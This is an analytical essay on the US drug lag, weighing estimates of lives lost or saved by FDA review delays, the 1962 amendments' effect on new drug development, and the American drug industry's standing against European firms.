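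An estimate of the harm done by delaying practolol should therefore subtract the injuries it would have caused, including those to people taking it for other conditions. It should also compare practolol with the other beta-blockers that patients could have taken. If timolol protects the heart equally well without causing the same injuries, a country gains from having timolol sooner but not from also having practolol.

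### Gieringer's national estimate

Gieringer, a policy consultant at Stanford, wanted to let patients buy unapproved drugs that carried warnings. To support this, he tried to compare all the lives lost through delay with all the harm caution had prevented.

To estimate the lives lost to delay, Gieringer looked at American death rates from 11 causes, including stroke, tuberculosis and pneumonia, between 1950 and 1977. With the help of physicians and pharmacologists, he guessed how much of each decline was due to drugs. He concluded that drugs had reduced annual deaths by 50 to 102 per 100,000 people over the 27 years, which means the reduction grew by about 1.9 to 3.8 per 100,000 each year. If every improvement had come a year later, the death rate in any given year would have been higher by that amount. In a population of 200 million, that is 37,000 to 76,000 extra deaths per decade. Gieringer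 then scaled the result to review times of 8 to 19 months and allowed for excluding tuberculosis, whose main drugs appeared before 1950. His final range was 21,000 to 120,000 lives lost per decade.

To estimate the benefit, he listed the known drug accidents since 1950 that killed or disabled at least 100 people. The three largest involved thalidomide, a high-strength asthma inhaler sold in Britain and elsewhere, and clioquinol, a diarrhoea drug that crippled or blinded thousands of people in Japan. He calculated that the United States would have had another 1,000 deaths and 8,000 disabling injuries in 30 years if it had matched the casualty rate of other developed countries. He rounded this up generously to 5,000 casualties per decade, or 10,000 at worst.

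Gieringer measured the benefit of American caution against the record of other countries, which also reviewed drugs, but he measured its cost against no review at all, since he counted all 8 to 19 months as delay. The GAO had found that British reviews of important drugs took five months. Subtracting those five months lowers his range to about 8,000 to 89,000 lives lost per decade. The low end then overlaps with his range for the harm prevented, although most of that harm was injury rather than death.

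Over 70 percent of the decline in deaths that Gieringer credited to drugs came from high blood pressure and stroke. But he acknowledged that doctors made little use of blood-pressure drugs until a public education campaign more than a decade after the first ones appeared. Surveys found that about 12 percent of people with high blood pressure had it under control in the early 1960s, and 45 percent or more after the campaign. If the campaign caused most of that change, approving the drugs a year earlier would have made little difference. Gieringer argued that the FDA was partly to blame for the slow uptake, because for years it approved the drugs only for severe cases and barred companies from advertising other uses. At the opposite extreme, if delay would not have postponed these gains at all, the estimate for a one-year delay falls to between 8,000 and 22,000 lives lost per decade.

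He also noted that most of the drugs behind his figures were approved before 1962, when reviews were short. His range is therefore a projection of how many deaths delay would cause if later drugs were as valuable as those of the 1950s, and he did not count people who died because of the 1962 amendments. The range may also be too low, since it omits cancer drugs, nonfatal illness, and drugs that companies never brought to market. The estimate makes it likely that long reviews of important drugs caused more deaths than they prevented, but it has too many unknowns to show how many times more.

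### Wardell's balance sheet for Britain

In *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag*, Wardell (1974) compared the United States with Britain, where new drugs became available sooner. He concluded that Britain had suffered more harm from new drugs but had gained on balance. He and Lasagna set out the evidence in their book.

They argued first that new drugs caused only a small part of the harm that medicines do. Researchers had followed up 100 randomly chosen reports of adverse reactions in Britain and judged that drugs had probably caused 14 deaths. All 14 involved drugs that had been sold in Britain for at least ten years and were also available in the United States. In New Zealand, which approved new drugs in much the same pattern as Britain, doctors reported 93 deaths in four years. Only 6.5 percent involved a new drug and no older drug that could also explain the death.

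The worst British episode of the period was a wave of asthma deaths in the 1960s. Gieringer attributes about 3,500 deaths in Britain and other countries to high-strength inhalers, but Wardell and Lasagna treated the cause as unsettled. They did not count the episode as evidence against new drugs, because the active ingredient, isoproterenol, was an old one and the danger came from heavy use that trials before sale could not have detected. But they blamed the British for ignoring an Australian warning for three years.

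They had no comparable count of benefits. They relied on examples such as the asthma drug albuterol, and admitted that nobody had a method for measuring the total good that drugs do in a community. Their conclusion that Britain gained is therefore a judgement, though a reasonable one given how little of the recorded harm came from new drugs. The evidence on harm also stops too early. The New Zealand reports end in March 1972 and the British ones earlier still, several years before practolol left the market.

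Britain also monitored drugs more closely after approving them. British doctors reported adverse reactions at nearly ten times the American rate per person, and the government could intensively monitor a new drug that raised concerns. So the British record supports approving drugs faster and then monitoring them well. It is weaker evidence for shortening American reviews without improving monitoring, because American monitoring was much poorer.

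### Visible and invisible deaths

Critics say the FDA is slow because the victims of a harmful drug are easier to see than the victims of a slow review. Alexander Schmidt, Kennedy's predecessor at the FDA, said that he could find no case where a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, but that hearings to criticise its approvals were too frequent to count.

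In Wardell's example, the FDA relied on 13 published studies that it considered well controlled when it approved propranolol for angina. A consultant to a House subcommittee then found unacceptable faults in all 13, and the committee asserted that the agency had broken the law. Wardell thought the approval was at least six years late.

If this explanation is right, we would expect the FDA to move faster when the people waiting are visible, and sometimes it has. In 1970 it approved L-dopa, a drug for Parkinson's disease, before the usual large final trials, but required a study of more than 1,000 patients after the drug went on sale. According to Wardell, congressmen with the disease had pressed for the early approval. AIDS patients later organised and won quicker access to drugs.

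These cases also show that pressure can come from both sides. Congress held hearings on the drug lag in 1979, and Gieringer credits them with prompting the FDA to create a faster route for important drugs. Drug companies also know how much each month of waiting costs them in sales. CEI replies that companies rarely complain in public about an agency that will decide on their next product.

Defenders of the FDA answer that the people protected by caution cannot be identified either. Kennedy argued that some beta-blockers might cause tumours, and that requiring long animal studies first had "spared patients in the US a potentially dangerous kind of exposure". The Americans whom practolol would have injured do not know they avoided harm. When a company drops a harmful drug because it expects the FDA to reject it, and no other country sells it, there are no casualties to count. Gieringer's list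 of accidents leaves out such drugs.

CEI wanted the government to make the invisible deaths public by estimating, whenever it approved an important drug, how many people had died during the review. Frank Young, then the FDA commissioner, told CEI in 1989 that such estimates were possible but that others should make them, because his staff could hardly meet their existing deadlines. The proposal would have corrected one bias but introduced another, because it covered only approved drugs and so would never include a harmful drug that a review kept off the market. It would also treat every approved drug as a good one on the day of approval. One such drug would have been Oraflex, an arthritis drug that the FDA approved by its faster route in 1982. It soon left the market, after deaths in Britain and the United States that Gieringer puts at more than 70.

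## Whether the 1962 law cut the number of new drugs

The estimates of lives lost cover drugs that reached Americans late. Critics also blamed the 1962 amendments for drugs that companies never developed, because having to prove effectiveness made every new drug more expensive to develop. Nobody can list those drugs, so economists have tried to estimate how many there were from the number of new drugs that did appear.

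Studies of the law's effect usually count new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active substance is new to the market. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman compared how many appeared before and after the law. He also counted new combinations of existing substances and copies sold under new brand names.

| Period | New chemical entities per year | Other new drugs per year |
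|---|---|---|
| 1951–54 | 39 | 303 |
| 1955–58 | 42 | 352 |
| 1959–62 | 44 | 239 |
| 1963–66 | 17 | 120 |
| 1967–70 | 15 | 69 |

An average of 42 new chemical entities a year went on sale in the United States from 1951 to 1962, compared with 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. The number of other new drugs fell by about two thirds, although that decline had begun by 1959–62.

### Peltzman's forecast

Peltzman forecast how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the new law, since the number might have changed anyway. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) describes his method. He assumed that when the market for drugs grows, companies develop more of them after some delay. He measured the market by the number of prescriptions filled outside hospitals and by spending on doctors' services. He then used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate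 how the number of new drugs responded to the market. Extending that relationship past 1962 gave a forecast of 41 new chemical entities a year, according to Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* (2021). Only 16 a year appeared, and Peltzman attributed the whole difference of 25 to the law.

His forecast depended only on demand. If anything besides the law made drugs harder to develop after 1962, his estimate of the law's effect includes that too.

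The timing suggests that something besides the law contributed to the fall in new drugs. Grabowski and colleagues count 93 new chemical entities for 1962–66, and based on Peltzman's averages, about 68 of them came in the last four years. That leaves about 25 for 1962, compared with an average of 47 a year from 1957 to 1961. President Kennedy signed the law in October 1962, so most of that drop came too early for the new requirements to have caused it. The two lists may differ slightly, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop. One possible cause is thalidomide, which was already making companies, doctors and the FDA more cautious.

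Another possible explanation is that drugs were only delayed. Estimates used by Grabowski and colleagues show the FDA's average approval time rising from 7 months before 1962 to 27 months from 1967 onwards. While approval times are rising, fewer drugs are approved each year, even if companies submit as many as before. Adding 20 months over five or six years would temporarily reduce approvals by about 30 percent. Approvals should have recovered once approval times stopped rising, but they averaged only 15 a year from 1967 to 1970. Longer reviews can therefore explain part of the initial fall, but not why the number stayed low.

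### What the missing drugs were worth

Peltzman valued the missing drugs using consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would pay for something and what they actually pay. If three patients would pay at most $20, $12 and $6 for a drug that costs $5, their surpluses are $15, $7 and $1, for a total of $23. If the drug never appears, they lose $23 rather than $38, because they keep the $15 they would have spent.

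The law could also save buyers money by keeping useless drugs off the market. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been misleading doctors with exaggerated claims, doctors would prescribe a new drug heavily at first and less as they learned the truth. He compared demand for new drugs soon after they went on sale with demand four years later. He found little difference, either before or after 1962, and concluded that doctors had wasted little money on ineffective drugs.

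Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, reports that the law saved consumers about $100 million a year in spending on ineffective drugs. It cost them $300 million to $400 million a year because fewer new drugs appeared and companies could give doctors less information about them. Higher prices from weaker competition cost them about $50 million more. The net loss was therefore $250 million to $350 million a year, which Peltzman likened to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

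These costs are about four times the benefit. *Unintended Consequences*, a later article from Chicago Booth, where Peltzman taught, overstates his result by saying he found that the cost of delay exceeded the benefit "by orders of magnitude".

The estimate of waste depends on doctors learning from experience, but Seidman points out that they usually can't learn much about a drug without a large controlled experiment. If patients would have recovered anyway, a useless drug can seem to work for years, and demand for it will stay steady. Doctors also choose their patients' drugs but don't pay for them, so sales are a poor guide to what a well-informed patient would pay.

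Senator Gaylord Nelson pressed this point when Peltzman testified before his subcommittee in 1973. Peltzman argued that a drug with real scientific merit should at least sell better than the average one. Nelson then cited a drug that doctors prescribed often, although most experts thought it should rarely be used. Peltzman's test is a reasonable way to check whether major advances had disappeared, but it doesn't show that a drug's sales accurately measure its value in dollars.

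As evidence that did not depend on sales, Peltzman had also used the judgements of hospitals, panels advising state welfare agencies, and the American Medical Association's drug council. *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (Grabowski, 1976) reports that, by these judgements, at most about 10 percent of the new drugs introduced before 1962 were ineffective, and the share was roughly the same afterwards. If the law had removed only those ineffective drugs, the yearly number of new drugs would have fallen from 42 to about 38. These judgements are better evidence than the sales figures that the law also kept effective drugs from patients.

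Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that was available in Britain but not in America. Peltzman mentioned two beta-blockers, practolol and oxprenolol, but said that he was not a pharmacologist and that his argument also concerned drugs nobody had developed. He was right that a list of foreign drugs could not settle whether the law had kept drugs from being developed. But without such a list, his estimate depended heavily on the forecast, and any error in it would carry over into the dollar figures.

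Two other economists raised technical questions about the study at the hearings. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) then commented on the study in the *Journal of Political Economy*, where it had first appeared. An economist working for a government panel on drug regulation concluded that the available evidence was not enough for a firm judgement about the law's overall effect on consumers.

The 5 to 10 percent figure also leaves out most of the argument about safety. Peltzman separately tried to weigh an occasional disaster like thalidomide against delays to major treatments. According to Seidman, he thought the safest conclusion was that the law had so far neither made drugs much safer nor held back any extraordinary advance. He still suspected that Americans would be better off accepting more risk to get new drugs sooner.

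### Whether only minor drugs disappeared

The FDA's first defence, as Commissioner Schmidt stated it in 1974, was that truly important drugs had reached the market at a fairly stable rate for 22 years. Peltzman replied that the FDA's criteria for importance were highly subjective and that an unpublished version of the agency's own list showed a statistically significant fall in the number of important new drugs.

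Grabowski collected four lists of important drugs that the FDA produced between 1971 and 1974. The lists differ widely. For 1959, the 1971 list has 21 drugs and the 1974 list has four. The yearly averages are as follows.

| FDA list | 1951–54 | 1955–62 | 1963–70 | Change from 1955–62 to 1963–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 9.1 | −37% |
| 1972 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 4.9 | −20% |
| 1973 | 9.0 | 6.6 | 5.9 | −11% |
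| 1974 | 10.0 | 4.4 | 4.3 | −3% |

Over the same years the number of all new chemical entities fell by 63 percent. So important drugs declined much less than drugs in general on every list. But only the 1974 list supports the claim that important drugs did not decline at all, and even that list shows a large drop between the early and late 1950s. Each new list also showed a smaller fall after 1962 than the previous list had, at a time when critics were blaming the agency for that fall.

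Sales figures are evidence against the view that most of the missing drugs were trivial. If they had been, the drugs that still appeared should have sold better on average than earlier ones. Grabowski and colleagues found that new chemical entities introduced in 1957–61 accounted for 20 percent of American prescription-drug sales, while those introduced in 1967–71 accounted for 5.5 percent. The number of new drugs had fallen by about two thirds and their share of sales by nearly three quarters, so the average new drug had a slightly smaller share than before.

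However, sales can understate the medical importance of a breakthrough for a rare disease and overstate that of a small improvement on a popular drug. The 1962 law also restricted advertising, which could have reduced sales of equally good drugs. The FDA's lists measure medical importance more directly, but the agency had a stake in the results. The number of minor drugs probably fell most, and the number of important ones probably fell too, but the lists are too inconsistent to show by how much.

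Minor drugs can still be useful, as Wardell argued, but the 25 missing drugs a year in Peltzman's forecast were not 25 missing breakthroughs.

### Whether researchers had run out of opportunities

The FDA's other explanation was that companies had already made the easier discoveries. The 1940s and 1950s had produced antibiotics, tranquillisers and drugs for high blood pressure. Schmidt argued that medical knowledge was now "on a plateau" and that further progress would require a better understanding of diseases such as cancer. He pointed out that the number of new drugs had also fallen in Britain, France and West Germany, where the American law did not apply.

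This is weaker evidence than it seems, because those countries had tightened their own rules after thalidomide and American companies supplied many of their new drugs. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977), Grabowski and Vernon counted 57 drugs from American laboratories that went on sale in Britain in 1960–62 and 24 in 1966–68. If the law made American companies less productive, British patients would also have received fewer new drugs.

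The economist Martin Baily had tried to separate the two causes using American data alone. He assumed that opportunities shrank as companies introduced more drugs, and he measured this by the average number introduced over an earlier seven-year period. With data from 1954 to 1969, he found that both regulation and shrinking opportunities had raised the cost of a new drug, and that regulation had raised it almost fourfold. But when Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, his measure of shrinking opportunities no longer had any detectable effect. The number of past drugs is also a poor measure of opportunities, because a discovery can open new lines of research as well as use up old ones.

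### Britain as a comparison

Grabowski and colleagues used Britain to estimate what would have happened in America without the law. Any shortage of scientific opportunities would have affected British companies too, and they had access to the same new safety tests. Thalidomide had also harmed far more people in Britain than in America. But Britain did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971.

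For each country, the researchers counted the new chemical entities that its own laboratories discovered and that went on sale there, then divided that count by the industry's research spending about five years earlier. The inverse of their figures is the research spending per new drug, given here in millions of 1963 dollars.

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
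| 1962–66 | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| 1966–70 | 25.6 | 6.9 |
| 1970–74 | 34.5 | 16.4 |

About half of American research spending went to other kinds of products, so changes in spending per new drug are more informative than its level. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, spending per new drug rose about sixfold in America and about threefold in Britain. If American spending per new drug would have risen threefold without regulation, then regulation roughly doubled the cost.

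A more formal version of the comparison produced a similar estimate. British research productivity fell by about 15 percent a year during the 1960s. Grabowski and colleagues assumed that American productivity would have fallen at the same rate, then estimated how much further it dropped after 1962. From the extra drop, they calculated that regulation had multiplied the cost of a new drug by 2.3. When they measured regulation by the FDA's average approval time instead, the factor was 1.9. Allowing for the growing delay between research and sale reduced both figures slightly, and their final range was 1.8 to 2.3.

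This range covers only the differences between their methods. The t-statistic they report, which compares an estimate with its standard error, implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.5 to 3.7 around the 2.3 estimate. That interval doesn't account for uncertainty about the British trend. They also had British data for only two years before 1962, a short baseline for an industry whose output varied so much from year to year.

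The estimate is probably too low, because the researchers treated the whole increase in the cost of British drugs as unrelated to regulation. Regulation may have caused some of that increase, since Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 and British companies that wanted to sell in America had to meet American requirements.

A third bias works in the opposite direction if the question is how many drugs companies invented. The study counted an American discovery only once it was on sale in America, so it treated a drug sold only abroad as a failure of American research. Grabowski and Vernon found that 21 drugs from American laboratories went on sale in Britain in 1969–71. Five of these had not reached the American market, though British patients were already taking them.

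The figures for the early 1970s are harder to interpret. Between 1960–61 and 1970–74, spending per new drug rose eightfold in America and nearly sevenfold in Britain, so most of the earlier difference between the two countries had gone. Grabowski and colleagues suggest that Britain's stricter rules of 1971 caused its sudden rise. If so, the same kind of law reduced research productivity in both countries, which would strengthen their case. But British companies might instead have run out of good opportunities a few years after American ones did, in which case the study overstates the effect of the American law. The totals for each country can't show which explanation is right.

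Even if American regulation reduced the number of new drugs, the requirement to prove effectiveness may not have been the only cause. The FDA had also become stricter about safety, and its decisions depended on which officials made them. Staff told Seidman that one official was so suspicious of drug companies that the agency approved no new heart and circulation drugs between 1968 and 1972. The FDA then reorganised and approved several, without any change in the law. A comparison with Britain measures the effect of American regulation as a whole, including this official's caution, although Congress could have kept the 1962 requirements without that caution.

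The British comparison makes Peltzman's estimate look somewhat high. If American companies had spent the same amount on research but each new drug had cost them 1.8 to 2.3 times less, they would have introduced roughly 29 to 37 new chemical entities a year instead of 16. Regulation would then account for between half and four fifths of the fall from 42 to 16. The real share could be higher, because cheaper development would probably have encouraged companies to spend more on research.

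A smaller effect also reduces the cost to consumers. If regulation caused only half of the $300 million to $400 million loss, and Peltzman's other figures are right, the net loss falls to between $100 million and $150 million a year, about 40 percent of his figure and equivalent to a tax of roughly 2 to 4 percent. If doctors also wasted more on ineffective drugs than he thought, there may be no net loss. The evidence that regulation reduced the number of new drugs is therefore much stronger than the evidence that consumers were worse off as a result.

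### Mulligan's return to the question

Casey Mulligan, an economist at the University of Chicago, said that perhaps the greatest difficulty in Peltzman's work was valuing unknown drugs. He looked for recent cases where the product was known, so that he could more directly estimate the cost of keeping it off the market.

His first case was generic drugs, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired. The FDA has already approved the original as effective, so blocking a copy does little to protect patients from useless medicine. Yet in 2015 the median generic application took 42 months to approve. The FDA then gave priority to drugs with few competitors, and approvals rose from 1,286 in the two years before May 2017 to 1,754 in the next two.

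More competition lowers prices but also reduces what inventors earn after their patents expire, which may discourage them from developing new drugs. Mulligan modeled both effects, along with the cost of applying to the FDA. In the model, a single generic competitor left society slightly worse off than none, while two or more left it better off. He estimated that the increase in competitors between 2012 and 2020 produced a net gain equal to a little over 1 percent of the profits inventors earned under patent.

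That is much smaller than Peltzman's estimate of the cost of the 1962 law, which Mulligan puts at about 8 percent of industry revenue. It also depends on the strong assumptions that patents already lasted the ideal length of time and that lower barriers caused all of the increase in competitors. And because every generic is a copy, the case provides little evidence about whether regulation prevents companies from inventing drugs.

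Mulligan's second case was the COVID-19 vaccines. He estimated the cost of a six-month delay in the United States, assuming 500,000 COVID deaths a year, a vaccine that prevented 90 percent of them, and a value of $2.1 million per life. He chose that value to reflect the age and poor health of many of the people who died. The deaths alone came to about $470 billion:

0.5 years × 500,000 deaths × 0.9 × $2.1 million

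Mulligan then used a second method that included the work, schooling and other activities people gave up to avoid infection. The total cost was between $0.7 trillion and $2 trillion, depending on how far a vaccine would restore normal life. He argued that Peltzman's approach misses part of this cost, because people who can't get an approved treatment often turn to substitutes that the FDA doesn't regulate. Some of these, such as closing schools, may do much harm and little good.

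The vaccine estimate uses a real product, so it doesn't have to guess the value of a drug that never existed, but that product turned out to be exceptionally valuable. The government also sped up the approval of COVID-19 vaccines, and the six-month delay is hypothetical, not a measurement of how long the FDA held them up. Some of the time before approval was spent on trials that showed the vaccines worked. Without those trials, nobody could have known in advance that a vaccine would prevent 90 percent of deaths.

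## Whether the American drug industry lost ground to Europe

A slow FDA can harm American patients without harming American drug companies, because foreign companies have to wait for its approval too. When a review kept a British heart drug from American patients, American companies that sold older heart drugs had one less competitor.

Foreign companies had a lot at stake in American approvals. The National Academies' *Competitive Position of the U.S. Pharmaceutical Industry*, part of a 1983 study, reports that Roche Laboratories, a subsidiary of a Swiss firm, sold more medicines to Americans in the mid-1970s than any other company. The foreword to Grabowski's 1976 book, which is highly critical of the FDA, acknowledges that American requirements applied to foreign firms too, and attributes part of a worldwide fall in new drugs to the 1962 law.

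American companies could still suffer more than foreign ones, because they depended more on American sales. Suppose an American company makes 60 percent of its sales in the United States and a Swiss company makes 30 percent there. If delays cost each company a tenth of its American sales, the American company loses 6 percent of its revenue and the Swiss company 3 percent. Another chapter of the 1983 study, the National Academies' *Determinants of National Pharmaceutical Competitive Advantage*, makes this argument about research as well as sales.

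Some American rules also applied to work done in the United States, such as testing drugs on people or making them for export. These rules could lead companies to move laboratories and factories abroad, though a company that did so might lose very little.

### Patents, trials and factories

An American patent at the time lasted 17 years from the date the government issued it. Companies usually held the patent on a drug long before they could sell it, so testing and review used up part of the 17 years. The time left when a drug goes on sale is its effective patent life. Schwartzman, in *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, estimated an average of 12.4 years for drugs introduced in 1970–73, 1.5 years less than for those introduced in 1966–69. The National Academies' *Options for American Industrial Policy* gives averages of 13.5 years for 1968, 10.5 for 1978 and 6.8 for 1981. These averages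 vary a lot from year to year because few drugs appeared in each, with 14.4 years in 1970 and 10.9 in 1972.

A shorter patent life in America reduces what any company can earn there, so it puts American companies at a disadvantage only to the extent that they depend on that market more than European companies do. Congress restored part of the lost patent time in the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, which also made it easier to sell generic copies. Blau, Lyman and colleagues (2026), in *Pharmaceutical Innovation and Drug Policy*, found that drug companies' research spending then rose markedly compared with spending in other industries. That suggests patent life affects how much research companies do, although biotechnology was also growing quickly. European companies received the same extensions on drugs they sold in America, so the rise in spending doesn't show that American companies gained on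 them.

The rules on human trials gave companies a reason to start testing elsewhere. Grabowski and Vernon describe a survey of 15 large American companies. Before 1966, these companies tested nearly all their new compounds in the United States first, but by 1974 they were testing about half of them abroad first. The FDA's reluctance to accept foreign trials made this less attractive, but fewer than one in ten compounds that entered human trials ever reached the market. A company could therefore screen many compounds abroad and repeat the trials in America only for the few that looked promising.

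Companies also began selling their drugs abroad first. Two thirds of the American discoveries that went on sale in Britain in 1960–62 were already on sale in the United States. Of the 28 that went on sale in Britain in 1972–74, only 8 were. This was bad for American patients, but it let the companies earn money in Britain while they waited for FDA approval.

The export ban was the rule that most clearly penalised production in America. The 1938 law prohibited companies from exporting a new drug that the FDA had not approved, even to a country whose own regulator had approved it. The National Academies panel attributed the ban to a drafting error. A company waiting for FDA approval could sell its drug in Britain if it made the drug in Switzerland, but not if it made it in New Jersey. American companies' production abroad grew from $0.7 billion in 1963 to more than $6 billion in 1978, when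 it made up 40 percent of their total output.

Many of those factories would have gone abroad anyway. Many countries banned imports of finished medicines, and France in practice approved a drug only if the company had made and tested it there. The National Academies panel attributed the move in production to these barriers and to faster growth in foreign demand. It concluded that the United States had lost jobs and income, but that the harm to American companies was hard to determine and possibly minor.

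The timing also suggests that the ban was not the main reason the American share of world drug exports fell. The share was 30 percent in 1960, 16 percent in 1965 and 13 percent in 1975. The ban had been in force since 1938, but it mattered most when the FDA was much slower than foreign regulators. FDA approval times were still rising in the mid-1960s, so the ban should have reduced the share most after 1965, when it fell by only three points.

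Congress relaxed the ban with the Drug Export Amendments Act of 1986, which allowed companies, under certain conditions, to export drugs to 21 developed countries before the FDA had approved them.

### Small companies and large ones

Companies with many drugs in development can more easily bear higher testing costs. Grabowski and Vernon found that 51 companies introduced at least one new chemical entity in the United States in 1957–61, compared with 23 in 1967–71. Some of that decline would be expected, because the number of new drugs fell from 233 to 76. But the four largest companies' share of new-drug sales also rose from 24 percent to 49 percent, while their share of all drug sales stayed at about 26 percent.

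Sales of new drugs in Britain became less concentrated during the 1960s. The National Academies panel warned that this might not mean small British companies were doing well, because foreign firms were entering the market at the time.

Lacy Glenn Thomas, the economist who drafted the 1983 study, later estimated how regulation affected companies of different sizes. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas 1990) used Britain as the comparison, as his earlier work with Grabowski and Vernon had, and found that the rules devastated the research productivity of smaller American companies. The largest companies' productivity fell only moderately, and they apparently gained more from having fewer competitors than they lost.

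If Thomas is right, regulation weakened many American companies without necessarily weakening the American industry as a whole. The companies that gained were also the ones most able to compete with large European firms.

Foreign competitors could still benefit from small companies' losses, and they bought some of these companies. Bayer, the German chemical group, bought Cutter Laboratories in 1973 and Miles Laboratories in 1978. The National Academies panel complained that American antitrust policy made such purchases harder for American companies and had delayed the merger of Parke-Davis and Warner-Lambert by almost seven years.

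### What the 1983 study found

The National Research Council's *The Competitive Status of the U.S. Pharmaceutical Industry* (1983) came from a panel that included the heads of Upjohn and Eli Lilly, a retired Merck executive, and William Wardell. They had an interest in concluding that regulation had damaged the industry, but the report's figures are mixed.

| American share of | Earlier | Later |
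|---|---|---|
| World drug research spending, by location | About 67%, early 1960s | About 33%, around 1980 |
| World drug production, by location | 38%, 1968 | 27%, 1978 |
| New compounds entering human trials in the US, by ownership | 72%, 1965–69 | 56%, 1975–79 |
| US drug patents, by ownership | 66%, 1963 | 50%, 1979 |
| Drug sales in the US, by ownership | 87%, 1965 | 80%, 1979 |
| New drugs introduced worldwide, by ownership | 24.5%, 1961–64 | 24.5%, 1975–77 |

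All of these are relative measures. American research and production were growing, but foreign research and production were growing faster.

American companies' share of the world's new drugs did not fall. The National Academies panel feared that it soon would, because research and early trials come years before a drug goes on sale. But the fall in early American trials may partly reflect the move to foreign testing. If an American company tries ten compounds in Britain and then tests only the best one in America, nine fewer compounds enter American trials, even though the company does as much research as before.

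American companies also lost market share at home, but they later regained most of it. Foreign-owned drugs accounted for 31 percent of sales of the 30 best-selling drugs in America in 1965, 46 percent in 1970 and 35 percent in 1980. Most of the recovery came before American reviews became much faster. A single drug could also account for most of a company's rapid growth, as the ulcer drug cimetidine did for SmithKline in the late 1970s.

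The American drug industry lost ground along with other American industries as Europe and Japan rebuilt after the war. The National Academies panel found that, among the largest companies in each industry, American companies' share of sales fell between 1959 and 1978 from 61 to 35 percent in pharmaceuticals, from 66 to 32 percent in chemicals, and from 90 to 32 percent in metal manufacturing. The American-owned share of US patents fell by 9 points in pharmaceuticals between 1963 and 1973, compared with 12 points across all industries.

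The panel thought research spending was different. The American share of drug research had halved, while the largest fall among the other industries the panel examined was 10 points. Wages or a shortage of scientists could not explain the decline, so the panel blamed government policies by elimination, including American ones that discouraged research and foreign ones that attracted it. It could not determine how much each policy had contributed.

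The comparison with other industries is weaker than it looks because the figures for those industries cover only 1967 to 1975. The drug industry's decline took nearly 20 years, and the panel noted that it was sharpest in the 1960s. Foreign governments also offered companies strong incentives to do research in their countries. In the mid-1970s, for example, British officials let companies count research costs when setting drug prices, but only for research done in Britain. The panel had good evidence that drug research was growing faster outside America, but much less evidence that the FDA was the main cause.

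### Strict rules in Britain and protection in France

In a 1994 article comparing Britain and France, Thomas argued that strict regulation could strengthen a country's drug companies. In his account, Britain's strict standards drove out weak companies and pushed the others to develop drugs that could sell anywhere. France protected its companies from foreign competition, so they could survive on minor products for the home market.

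In 1961–64 French companies introduced 17.5 percent of the world's new drugs and British companies 6.5 percent, but few French drugs sold widely abroad. *The Quantity And Quality Of Worldwide New Drug Introductions, 1982–2003* (Grabowski and Wang, 2006) counted drugs as "global" if they went on sale in at least four of seven large markets: the United States, Japan, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Italy. In 1982–92, 23 of 34 new British drugs were global, compared with 9 of 35 French ones.

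These counts fit Thomas's argument, but strict standards were not the only difference between the countries. Britain was also much more open to foreign companies. American-owned firms had 38 percent of its drug market in 1975, compared with 18 percent in France. British companies therefore had to compete with them at home, regardless of what the regulator required. Coyle and Alayande (2025) describe British policy towards pharmaceuticals as an "accidental" industrial policy, meaning that governments supported the industry without calling it industrial policy.

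British reviews were also much shorter than American ones. The British case is therefore evidence that high safety standards need not weaken an industry, but not that a long wait is harmless.

### After the lag shrank

The decline the panel feared did not happen. By Grabowski and Wang's count, American companies' share of the world's new drugs rose from about 25 percent in 1982–92 to 35 percent in 1993–2003, while Europe's fell from 48 to 42 percent and Japan's from 26 to 20 percent.

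Even at the height of the drug lag, American companies did well with drugs sold in many countries. Grabowski and Wang cite an earlier study of drugs that reached most of the world's 11 largest markets. American companies introduced 42 percent of these between 1970 and 1983, more than companies from any other country.

Their count also shows how American companies fared as the wait for American patients shrank. For each drug, they recorded the country where it first went on sale and the nationality of the company that first launched it, based on the company's headquarters. The percentages here come from their counts. A first-in-class drug is the first of its therapeutic type.

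| Type of new drug | American companies' share, 1982–92 | American companies' share, 1993–2003 | First sold in the US, 1982–92 | First sold in the US, 1993–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 35% | 9% | 36% |
| Global | 37% | 39% | 12% | 40% |
| First-in-class | 45% | 48% | 26% | 68% |

American patients went from usually waiting for first-in-class drugs to usually getting them first. Yet American companies' share of those drugs rose by only three percentage points, and their share of global drugs by two. If the lag had been holding American companies far behind European ones, both shares should have risen much more.

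However, drugs take a decade or more to develop, so companies began work on many of the later drugs before American reviews sped up in the 1990s, after the introduction of user fees. Any effect of faster reviews on research might not appear until after 2003.

Grabowski and Wang concluded that American companies had overtaken European ones in first-in-class drugs, biotechnology drugs and drugs for rare diseases. But by their own figures, American companies were already slightly ahead in all three categories in 1982–92. The American lead in first-in-class drugs grew from one drug (24 against 23) to three (30 against 27). European companies still introduced more new drugs overall, and more global drugs.

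Light (2009), in *Global Drug Discovery*, used the same counts to argue that Europe was pulling ahead. He divided each region's share of new drugs by its share of research spending:

research productivity = share of new drugs / share of research spending

For the earlier period he used spending in 1990, when the United States had 33 percent of the three regions' total. For the later period he used spending in 2000, when it had 48 percent. American productivity stayed almost the same, at 0.76 and then 0.75, while Europe's rose from 0.99 to 1.17. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Europe leads US in R&D productivity says Health Affairs* (2009), the American industry's trade association replied that he had ignored how European price controls discourage innovation.

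A larger problem for Light is the delay between spending and results. Much of the research behind the drugs of 1993–2003 took place well before 2000. Using the 1990 spending shares instead gives an American productivity of 1.08 and a European productivity of 0.88, which reverses his conclusion. The best year to use is probably between 1990 and 2000. He also counted spending by where the research took place, but drugs by where the company had its headquarters. When a Swiss company discovered a drug in its New Jersey laboratory, the spending counted as American and the drug as European.

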